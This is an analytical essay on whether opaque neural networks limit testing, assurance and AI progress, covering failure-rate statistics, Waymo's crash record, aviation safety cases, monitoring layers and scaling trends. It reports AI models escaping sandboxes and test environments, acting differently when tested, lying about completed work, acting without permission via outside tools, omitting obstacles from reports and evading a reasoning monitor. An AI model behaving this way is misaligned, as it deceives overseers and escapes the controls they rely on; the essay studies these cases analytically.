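Some of Worden's objections apply to nearly all software. No one can test a network on every possible input, but the same is true of a program that adds two 64-bit numbers. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ pairs of such numbers, and testing them all at a billion per second would take far longer than the age of the universe. Programmers trust the program anyway because, like Worden's pocket calculator, it has a short theory.

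Programmers can also test a component by itself, which they call unit testing. Engineers can do this with the experts in a network like FlexOlmo, but the results don't reliably carry over to the combined model. People can't be unit-tested either. A driving examiner watches a learner for less than an hour, which is enough because examiners already know a lot about people. Someone who can park and obey signs almost certainly knows not to drive through a crowd. Examiners of networks can't infer untested behavior from tested behavior in this way, because an agent may fail when someone merely rewords an instruction, as Rabanser and colleagues found.

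Boiten's point about coverage is stronger. Coverage is the share of a program's code that the tests have run. If they never ran the lines that handle leap years, they give no evidence that those lines work. In an ordinary network nearly every weight takes part in every computation, so one test covers nearly everything and the measure is useless. Some researchers instead count the units that a set of tests strongly activates. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found that raising this count produced tests that were less natural and caught fewer faults. Coverage is a modest guarantee even for ordinary software, though. Two tests can run 30 independent yes-or-no branches both ways, but there are over a billion routes through those branches.

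He goes too far when he says that regression testing, or rerunning old tests after a change, is impossible for networks. Chen and colleagues did it for the fixes their agents proposed. But engineers can't safely skip any of the old tests, because retraining can have side effects anywhere. By contrast, a programmer who changes a tax calculation can often show that the login page doesn't depend on it.

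The number of possible inputs matters less than Boiten suggests. A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen voters is about as accurate in a country of 300 million as in a city of 300,000. Random tests can likewise show roughly how often a system fails, even if nobody has a theory of how it works. This only partly answers Worden's case against extrapolating from tests, because a low average failure rate doesn't show which inputs cause the failures.

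### How far clean tests go

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of tasks. If the tests are independent, the chance that it passes n of them in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3.

After 300 clean tests, the failure rate could still be 1%. To show that it is below one in a million, you need about three million clean tests. If each result takes a minute to check, checking them all would take one person 25 years of full-time work. A single failure among the three million would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to nearly 1.6 in a million.

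Common faults are much easier to find. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* mentions that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape from a sandbox, an isolated test environment, in 1.5% of test runs. At that rate, 200 runs have a 95% chance of including at least one attempt.

Aircraft designers need far lower failure rates. By convention, a failure that would destroy a large airliner should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli (1993), two NASA researchers, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing could reach such levels. They also argued that running several separately written programs together doesn't avoid the problem.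 If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, independently, they fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places, and showing that the failures are independent takes as much testing as showing the low failure rate directly.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what people should expect of a program that has already run for a time t₀ without failing. If they start with no idea of the failure rate, and treat every rate as equally likely, the chance that the program survives a further time t is

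t₀/(t₀ + t).

Ten years without a failure therefore give only an even chance of another ten. Being 99% sure of one more year requires 99 years without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as good working methods and the record of similar products, but concluded that it couldn't make up for a shortfall this large.

Both papers were about conventional software. Nobody can show extremely low failure rates by testing alone, whether or not the system is opaque. Opacity matters because it removes much of the other evidence, such as proofs and reviews of the design, that engineers use when testing is not enough.

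The calculations also assume that the tests resemble use. Suppose 1% of the requests a model receives in use are of some unusual kind, the model fails on 1% of those, and the tests include none of them. The model then fails on at least one request in 10,000 overall, even if it passes three million tests. Attackers make this worse by searching for the unusual requests. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned, gives the same warning in Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*.

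### Waymo's record

A test matches real use perfectly if it takes place during real use. Waymo runs driverless taxis that rely heavily on neural networks to drive. Worden accepts that a network in a self-driving taxi is safe if the taxi can be expected to drive more safely than people and nobody can sabotage it.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far a driverless fleet would have to drive to show that its fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Americans had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles, so by the 3/n rule the fleet would need 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so evidence about them accumulates faster.

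By the end of January 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 56.7 million miles without a human driver. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared the cars' crash rates with those of human drivers. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports that American regulators require, and counted them regardless of who was at fault. The human figures came from police records for the same areas and kinds of street, adjusted for minor crashes that nobody reports and for the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most.

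The taxis had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 39% to 99%, because serious crashes are rare. The taxis also had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions. Waymo's later figures, covering 127 million miles by September 2025, show about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes.

The comparison's main weakness is that Waymo's own researchers chose the methods. The adjustment for unreported crashes involves some guesswork, although it matters less for serious crashes. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars without modern safety features, so the taxis would have a smaller advantage over a sober driver in a new car. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, which used insurance claims instead of police reports, still found a large difference. Over 25.3 million miles, the taxis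 led to two bodily injury claims, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers. The choice of benchmark seems very unlikely to explain a gap this large.

Driving more miles of the same kind also won't close every gap in the evidence. In late 2025, officials in Austin, Texas, found that Waymo's cars kept illegally passing stopped school buses. The company issued a software fix, but more violations followed, and it recalled about 3,000 vehicles to update them. The low injury rate was real, but it did not reveal this fault. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across the city, and so many cars asked Waymo's staff for confirmation at once that some stopped and blocked streets. Human drivers make mistakes separately, but copies of one program can all get stuck at the same time, which violates the assumption of independence. Millions of ordinary miles may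 not include an event that causes this.

Waymo also changes its software often, so its record combines many versions. Strictly speaking, each new version should start from zero miles, but the record justifies some trust in the next version because the company changes only part of the system and retests it first. The vehicle also has several kinds of sensor and separate software that checks the planned route, so the record supports trust in the whole vehicle, not in a network alone. With those qualifications, Waymo is a good counterexample to the claim that nobody can gain assurance about an opaque system. But the company had to put the system on the road to get most of the evidence, at first with people behind the wheel who could take over.

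### What aviation asks for instead

Aviation can't rely on this method for its most critical systems, because the required failure rates are too low and the early failures would kill too many people. Regulators don't ask for billions of hours of testing either. Developers of conventional software follow a standard called DO-178C, under which they trace the code back to written requirements. For the most critical programs, they also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a rule applies when the wheels are down and the speed is low, the tests must show that each condition affects whether the rule applies. A network's weights can't provide this kind of evidence from the design, because no weight corresponds to a requirement.

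The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has tried to develop a substitute called learning assurance. In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, it asks developers to define the conditions in which a network will operate, show that the training and test data represent those conditions, keep the two sets separate, and check that small changes in the input don't cause large changes in the output. The network must stop learning before approval. The paper covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them; EASA left more independent automation for later. In November 2025, EASA turned much of this guidance into its first formal proposal on AI for aviation.

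So EASA limits opaque networks to tasks for which the available evidence is enough, rather than banning them. For a small network, that evidence can include proofs. In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved several safety properties of experimental collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden units each. A language model is millions of times larger and has no comparably narrow task.

### Safety cases and a shelved model

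Aviation and other hazardous industries organise their evidence into safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that the designer first draws a boundary around the system and states the conditions in which people will use it. Designers usually argue that the system is safe when used as intended, not that it is safe under attack.

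These steps are fairly easy for a taxi that drives on mapped streets in a few cities. They are much harder for a general-purpose agent, because its users may ask for almost anything and some will try to misuse it. Even the boundary is hard to draw. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A boundary around the test environment would have left out most of the harm.

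On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that companies should have structured safety documents before they continue any large run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an aspiration. The company doubts that it can make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, citing the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". Boiten makes a similar argument in objecting to the kind of systems OpenAI builds. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company was using safety cases, and its new requirements were slowing releases.

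On the day it made the proposal, OpenAI also shelved a new model. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story, says that GPT-6.1 Astra had been due in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the original Wall Street Journal story, describes the model as better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that it was also more often dishonest about what it had or hadn't done, and more likely to act without permission, sometimes using outside tools when this could be unsafe.

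This is a poor example of an assurance limit. OpenAI had plenty of evidence about the model and held it back because the results were bad. The decision is also a success for regression testing, because the company found the decline by comparing the new model with the old one.

Faulty training goals are a better explanation of what went wrong. Training that rewards a model for finishing a task and doesn't penalise it for skipping permission will tend to produce a model that skips permission. A much smaller network could learn the same habit from the same rewards. Jain describes a trade-off between staying within the limits of a task and avoiding "laziness", or giving up too easily, and GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. OpenAI's proposed remedies fit this explanation. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists cleaning up the training tasks and penalising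 models that exploit flaws in them.

Complexity may still explain why OpenAI shelved the whole model instead of repairing it. If an ordinary program had lost its permission checks, programmers could probably have restored them and kept the other improvements; OpenAI had no such part to restore. But OpenAI also had little reason to hurry. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi points out that GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and reports that OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as normal business.

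An earlier decision is better evidence that a lack of assurance can delay development. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller experiments to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". The delay was short, though, since the hold ended on 28 August.

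Later pauses also had other causes. In September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* explains that a model in training had gained limited internet access through a misconfigured part of the network's address system. Engineers can find and fix that kind of mistake by conventional means, however opaque the model is. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed initial training of new models for six weeks but said the decision was independent of any safety incidents, which sounds more like general caution.

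The complexity explanation fits the November proposals best. Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki called for common limits on how capable models may become. Developers would promise not to cross them until people could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. If companies agreed, a lack of understanding would limit capability after all, but only because people had chosen to let it. Pachocki hasn't said where the first limit should be. OpenAI has a commercial interest in such rules, because pausing in September made it lose ground to competitors that were free to continue.

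### Making failures milder

Assurance can also come from safeguards that stop failures from doing much harm, and these can reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose an agent must cause harm in less than one task in a million. Engineers could show with 30,000 clean tests that it attempts something harmful in at most one task in 10,000. They could then stage 300 harmful actions and show that a monitoring system catches them all, which means it misses at most one in 100. Together, the two results give one in a million after about 30,300 tests instead of three million. (The overall confidence is slightly lower, because either bound could be wrong.)

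OpenAI now works partly this way. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. The system flagged the September incident within 15 minutes, and OpenAI says it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so. Robinson wants many more such layers, as in a nuclear power plant. He argues that OpenAI's habit of releasing systems and learning from the problems guarantees periodic failures, which might be tolerable for a taxi service but not for systems that could do much greater damage.

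The calculation works only if the monitor catches real harmful actions as reliably as staged ones. Butler and Finelli found the same problem with pairs of programs, because the situations that lead an agent to do harm may also be the ones in which the monitor fails. The problem may also get worse, since OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. That would support premise 4, that the difficulties grow with the models, but OpenAI gives no figures there, and more capable models differ from older ones in their training as well as their size.

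## Scaling trends: whether progress has slowed as models have grown

Premise 4 is that the trouble caused by opacity and a lack of separate parts gets worse as networks grow. Networks have already grown enormously, so if this trouble limits what models can do, progress should have started to slow. But a slowdown wouldn't prove that complexity was the cause, because a shortage of computing power, data or money could also slow progress.

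### What a complexity limit would look like

A company that can't get enough processors has to train smaller models than it wanted, but each processor is as useful as before. A company held back by complexity gains less and less from the same amount of computing power and needs more engineers and experiments for each improvement. More of its big projects also fail because nobody can work out what is wrong with them.

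Gains shrink as models grow even when nothing is going wrong. In the scaling-law formula, each doubling of a network's size cuts the part of its error due to limited size by 21%, so each doubling helps less than the one before, in small and large networks alike. If complexity were limiting progress, large models would perform worse than the trend in small ones predicts. A shortage of data could also cause this, so a test for a complexity limit has to compare models trained on about the same amount of data.

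### The record so far

A single benchmark can't show a long trend, because a test that is hard enough for new models is hopeless for old ones. The research institute Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. Every model has a capability C, and every benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which are related by

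score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit better scores 73%, and one four units better scores 98%. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores. The original paper had 1,324 scores, for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can still get comparable values, as long as other models have scores on both models' benchmarks. The calculation doesn't use the models' sizes or release dates, so it doesn't build in any trend.

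Epoch AI scaled its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, with no maximum score. A score means little by itself, but equal differences are supposed to represent equal improvements. When the index came out, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

On Epoch's index, OpenAI's o1 scored about 143 in December 2024 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch's page on Astra. That is a rise of about 14 points a year. Before reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, the best score rose by only 6 points a year. Epoch also fitted a straight line to the scores of leading reasoning models released up to June 2026. The line predicted 165 for Astra's release date, so Astra, the newest model on the index, scored slightly above the trend.

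Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that progress accelerated by 90% in April 2024. That estimate may be too precise, because when Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time. But there is no sign of the slowdown we would expect if complexity were limiting progress.

Other indexes mostly show similar results. Anthropic calculates its own version of Epoch's index, and *Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 Capabilities* reports that the 5.1 model scored 162.0 on it, exactly on the recent trend line. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, by 6 points. But the two models scored about the same on an earlier version of that index with different tests, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. The size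 of the latest step depends a lot on which tests are used, so a trend over several years is more reliable evidence.

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level maths problems, shows how quickly models can saturate a single benchmark. At its launch in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026, while GPT-5.5 later reached about 75% and Claude Fable 5 reached 88%. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a 98% score for that model, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Epoch had corrected the problems in June, after finding errors in 42% of the whole FrontierMath collection, so the early scores may have been too low, but errors on that scale can't account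 for most of the rise.

Both companies have since released newer models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check, in 30 hours. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims a score 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra's on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. These are the developers' own claims about tests they picked, but neither suggests that progress has stalled.

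### Better without being bigger

Premise 4 is about larger networks, but the index measures capability, so the index alone does not show that the premise is false. OpenAI has not disclosed Astra's parameter count (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6 Astra*), and other leading developers seldom publish theirs, so the evidence of size is mostly indirect. Among open models, larger ones tend to answer questions about obscure facts more accurately, and Artificial Analysis (2026) infers from Fable 5's factual accuracy that it may be larger than Anthropic's earlier public models.

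Open models have known sizes, and Epoch's index includes many of them:

| Model | Released | Parameters | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | February 2023 | 65 billion | 110 |
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 180 billion | 112 |
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 7 billion | 112 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 129 |
| Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | 31 billion | 142 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | April 2026 | 35 billion | 145 |

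Falcon and Mistral came out in the same month with the same score, though Falcon was about 25 times larger. The Qwen model has less than a tenth of the parameters of the largest Llama but scores 16 points higher. It also scores slightly higher than o1, the world's leading model sixteen months earlier. Epoch warns that developers of open models may train them harder for benchmarks, so some of this gain may not carry over to other work, but the conclusion would change only if almost none of it did.

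The Chinese company DeepSeek provides something close to a controlled experiment. It released DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, in December 2024. Less than a month later it released DeepSeek-R1, which it made from the same base network by adding reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The score rose from 133 to 140. By December 2025, a further version of about the same size had reached 146. That is 13 points in a little over eleven months, as fast as the leading models were improving, with practically no growth in the network. (DeepSeek was following a path that other companies had already found, which is easier than leading.)

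Some gains come from the software around a model rather than from its weights. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software for connecting a model to the games and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reasonably treats this gap as a reason to distrust the headline score. The gap also means that engineers can get a lot more out of a network without making it more complicated.

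This is evidence against a capability limit, because developers have a way to improve models even if larger networks prove unmanageable. It isn't much evidence against premise 4, because developers who found larger networks unmanageable might have chosen the same method.

### Comparing sizes within a family

A better test of premise 4 is to compare models of different sizes that the same team built in the same way. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on roughly the same data. On Epoch's index, the model with 8 billion parameters scores 115.4, the one with 70 billion scores 125.5, and the one with 405 billion scores 129.0. The score rises by 10.1 points with the first increase in size and by only 3.5 with the second.

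The scaling law predicts a smaller gain at large sizes. In Besiroglu's corrected formula, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters lowers the size penalty from 0.173 to 0.081, a reduction of 0.092. Going from 70 to 405 billion lowers it to 0.044, a reduction of 0.037, or about 40% as much. If index points rise in proportion to these reductions, the second jump should have gained 4.1 points. The actual gain was 0.6 points lower, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in the scores.

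Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder models, which also shared their training data, improve slightly more than the formula predicts. Their score rises by 10.4 points from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Given that rise, the formula predicts a gain of 6.0 points from 7 to 32 billion, and the actual gain is 6.5. This is a rough test, since the formula comes from different models and scores may not follow the loss so closely. Still, neither family clearly shows the big models doing worse than expected for their size.

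Ho and colleagues have one result that fits premise 4 better. Within a family, they find that capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of training compute:

C = k ln F + b

Here F is the number of operations used in training, k measures how much extra computing helps, and b measures how good the training method is. They found a k of 0.18 for the first LLaMA models, 0.20 for Llama 2 and only 0.12 for Llama 3.1. On the index's published scale, ten times as much computing raised scores by about 10 points for the first family and about 7 for Llama 3.1. They don't know why and are suspicious of the figure. The ordinary formula would explain much of the drop, because the Llama 3.1 family extends to much larger models, whose size penalty is already small. But the same drop in several more families, after allowing for that effect, would be real evidence for premise 4.

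The largest commercial models are probably larger than any of these, so the test could miss a difficulty that begins at several trillion parameters.

### How much effort each gain takes

Ho and colleagues also used k to estimate how fast training methods are improving. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.3 a year, so a company that kept its computing power constant would still gain about 7 points a year on the published scale. Equivalently, the computing power needed to reach a fixed capability fell to about a sixth each year, because e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6.

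The annual reduction could be anything from nothing to fiftyfold, depending on which family k is taken from. The estimate makes it likely that gains at equal computing power have continued, but it can't show whether they are getting smaller.

The leading models improved by 0.55 units a year in total. Better methods explain 0.3 of this, and the other 0.25 would require computing to grow about 4.4-fold a year. That agrees with Epoch's separate estimate that the computing used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year. Slightly less than half of the progress has therefore come from spending more, and spending can't keep growing this fast forever. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues found in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, a run that costs $1 billion today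 would cost $14 billion in three years and $80 billion in five.

Projects also involve many more people now. Meta's first LLaMA paper, in February 2023, had 14 authors. The Llama 3 report, seventeen months later, listed more than 500 contributors. Part of the difference is that companies now give credit more generously, and the Llama 3 team also worked on images and speech. But 14 people almost certainly couldn't have done all that work in the same time.

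So the effort behind each gain has probably risen, as a complexity limit predicts, but it has also risen in many other fields. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measured research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it. The number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but keeping up that pace now took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had then. The paper found similar declines in productivity in crop and medical research.

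Chip designers have good theories of how transistors work, and they build chips from separately tested parts. Their field meets both requirements in premise 3, yet new ideas still became harder to find. Rising effort in AI is therefore weak evidence that opaque networks are what make new ideas harder to find there.

The straight line on Epoch's chart could hide a decline in research productivity like the one Bloom found in chips. Chips improved steadily for four decades while the progress made per researcher fell enormously. If AI companies double their research effort every year and the index keeps rising by 14 points a year, the gain per unit of effort halves every year, but the chart doesn't show this. The decline would become visible only when the companies could no longer increase their effort.

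The cost of using a model is easier to observe, but it is a poor measure of the cost of developing one. In June 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reported that users got 5.7% more performance for double the price. By November, both Anthropic and OpenAI were charging less for better models. Prices depend on competition, chips and model size, so they are weak evidence of how hard engineers had to work.

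### Large models that disappointed

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and described it as its largest model yet. Developers paid 30 times as much per input token as for GPT-4o, and many people found the improvement hard to notice. OpenAI withdrew the model from its API less than five months after launch. Critics took this as proof that making models bigger had stopped working.

GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 on the index, about two points above the trend for models without reasoning training, so it was as good as should have been expected from a bigger model of that kind. It was disappointing because a better method, reasoning training, had overtaken it while it was being built. The reasoning model o1, which was already on sale, scored five points higher. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which scored 137.5 and was far cheaper to run than GPT-4.5.

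GPT-4.5 was difficult to build. In a 2025 video, *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, members of the team told Sam Altman that it had taken about two years and most of OpenAI's effort. For much of the training run, they were trying to track down several errors that seemed unrelated. Nearly all of them came from one rare fault in a standard function for adding up numbers, in software that OpenAI hadn't written. Faults like this occur in any large software project, and the team fixed this one in the ordinary way.

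Altman also asked how many people it would take to train GPT-4 again from scratch, and the answer was five to ten. The original effort had needed hundreds in 2022. The retrained network would be just as large and opaque, so most of the original difficulty must have come from doing something new, not from the number of weights. The team thought data would be the next obstacle, because computing power was growing faster than the supply of text.

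Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth is a better case for the complexity argument. Meta announced the model in April 2025. It has nearly two trillion parameters and uses 288 billion of them for each token. A month later, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had delayed the release because engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. Meta eventually replaced the Llama line with new models called Muse.

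Meta hasn't published an account of what went wrong. In *Meta Superintelligence* (2025), the research firm SemiAnalysis blamed several decisions. To reduce computation, Meta had divided long texts into chunks and restricted which earlier tokens each position could draw on, which could disrupt the model's reasoning at the edge of a chunk. Partway through training, Meta had also changed how the network chose experts, and it had problems with its data. SemiAnalysis thought the company lacked a leader who could decide between competing technical ideas.

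With a good theory of large networks, engineers might have predicted that the chunks would do this damage, so opacity may be partly responsible. More careful experiments on smaller models might also have revealed the problem. And a much smaller company soon succeeded with a comparable project. In July 2025 the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters and scores 140.6 on the index. Moonshot reports that the loss never spiked during training. Google's PaLM, the 2022 model with about twenty spikes, was roughly half the size. The larger network was easier to train in this respect because engineers had found a better rule for updating the weights.

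Two famous disappointments in one spring don't show that large projects fail more often than they used to. Showing that would require knowing how many large projects there have been, but companies rarely announce the ones they abandon. More companies also attempt large projects now.

### A forecast from 2021

People have predicted this kind of slowdown before. Neil Thompson, an economist at MIT, and three colleagues made a careful case for it in *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns*, published in IEEE Spectrum in 2021. They argued that neural networks take a lot of computing to train because they have so many more parameters than a traditional statistical model would use. In theory, halving a network's error should take at least 2⁴, or 16, times as much computing. They examined over a thousand research papers and found that the actual figure for image recognition was closer to 2⁹, or about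 500 times.

"Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns", a 2021 article, projected from past trends that training a model in 2025 to reach a 5% error rate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, would cost $100 billion and emit as much carbon as New York City does in a month. It concluded that researchers would have to find more efficient methods or accept much slower progress.

The prediction was roughly right for ImageNet. The best published error rate had reached about 9% by 2022 and hardly changed over the next few years, and nobody spent $100 billion to reduce it. The comparison is imperfect because some of the photographs are mislabeled and most researchers lost interest in ImageNet and moved to more ambitious problems.

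As a forecast for AI in general, the Thompson team's projection underestimated how much methods would improve. By Ho's central estimates, better methods multiply effective computing by 6 each year and extra computing multiplies it by 4.4, for a combined factor of about 26. At that rate, a task that needs 500 times as much computing would be within reach in less than two years, and most of the improvement would require no extra computing. Thompson's team had named more efficient methods as the way around the computing limit, so this progress has outpaced their forecast more than it has refuted their argument.

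Optimistic forecasts deserve the same suspicion. Ho and colleagues checked what someone would have predicted in September 2024 by extending the index's trend as it stood then. The forecast would have been too low, because reasoning models were about to arrive and the earlier scores gave no sign of them. Progress could also slow with as little warning. If networks do become unmanageable at some size that nobody has reached, progress in the years before that will look just like progress since 2024.

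### Research done by AI

Allen and Greaves's complexity brake depends on how much people can understand. If AI systems did the research, that limit might stop mattering, because a program can run thousands of experiments without anyone holding all the results in mind. Chen's agents have already proposed 1,601 ways to repair faulty models, more than a human team would have the patience to try.

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company added to its products and research in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September it said that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to judge which work Claude had led.

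OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", its term for a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still decide what to research. According to Help Net Security, a person had to step in on over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the system completed.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi quotes OpenAI's later statement that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model the company has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

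AI systems could do this much of the work without making progress any faster. If Claude's 26% of the work took no time and the other 74% took as long as before, the whole would go 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). That would raise the index's growth from 14 points a year to about 19. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra, the best score rose at about 16 points a year, and each score is uncertain by a few points. Progress may therefore have accelerated modestly, but not by a large amount.

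Ramez Naam made a similar complaint in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026). He read OpenAI's published results as showing that its models' performance on the company's real research tasks had been flat. Independent evidence supports some of this doubt. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original authors reviewed the results and rejected both.

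You would expect that combination if the agents are much better at running experiments than at judging which ones are worth running. Such agents would relieve the shortage of engineers long before the shortage of good ideas.

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) doubts that even fully automated AI research would quickly lead to systems that are good at everything. He argues that getting good at solving problems requires a supply of those problems, which comes from slow, expensive work in the real world. A model can practise programming inside a data centre, but not running a hospital. If he is right, progress outside maths and code may be limited by a lack of experience, regardless of whether anyone understands the weights.

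Even if AI agents do the research, people may still struggle to understand it. A manager who can't follow all the experiments has to rely on the agent's report, and OpenAI found that both of its new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading a monitor that reads its reasoning. But it costs 20% less per token than GPT-6 Astra, so it may well be no larger, and its skill at evasion is weak support for premise 4.
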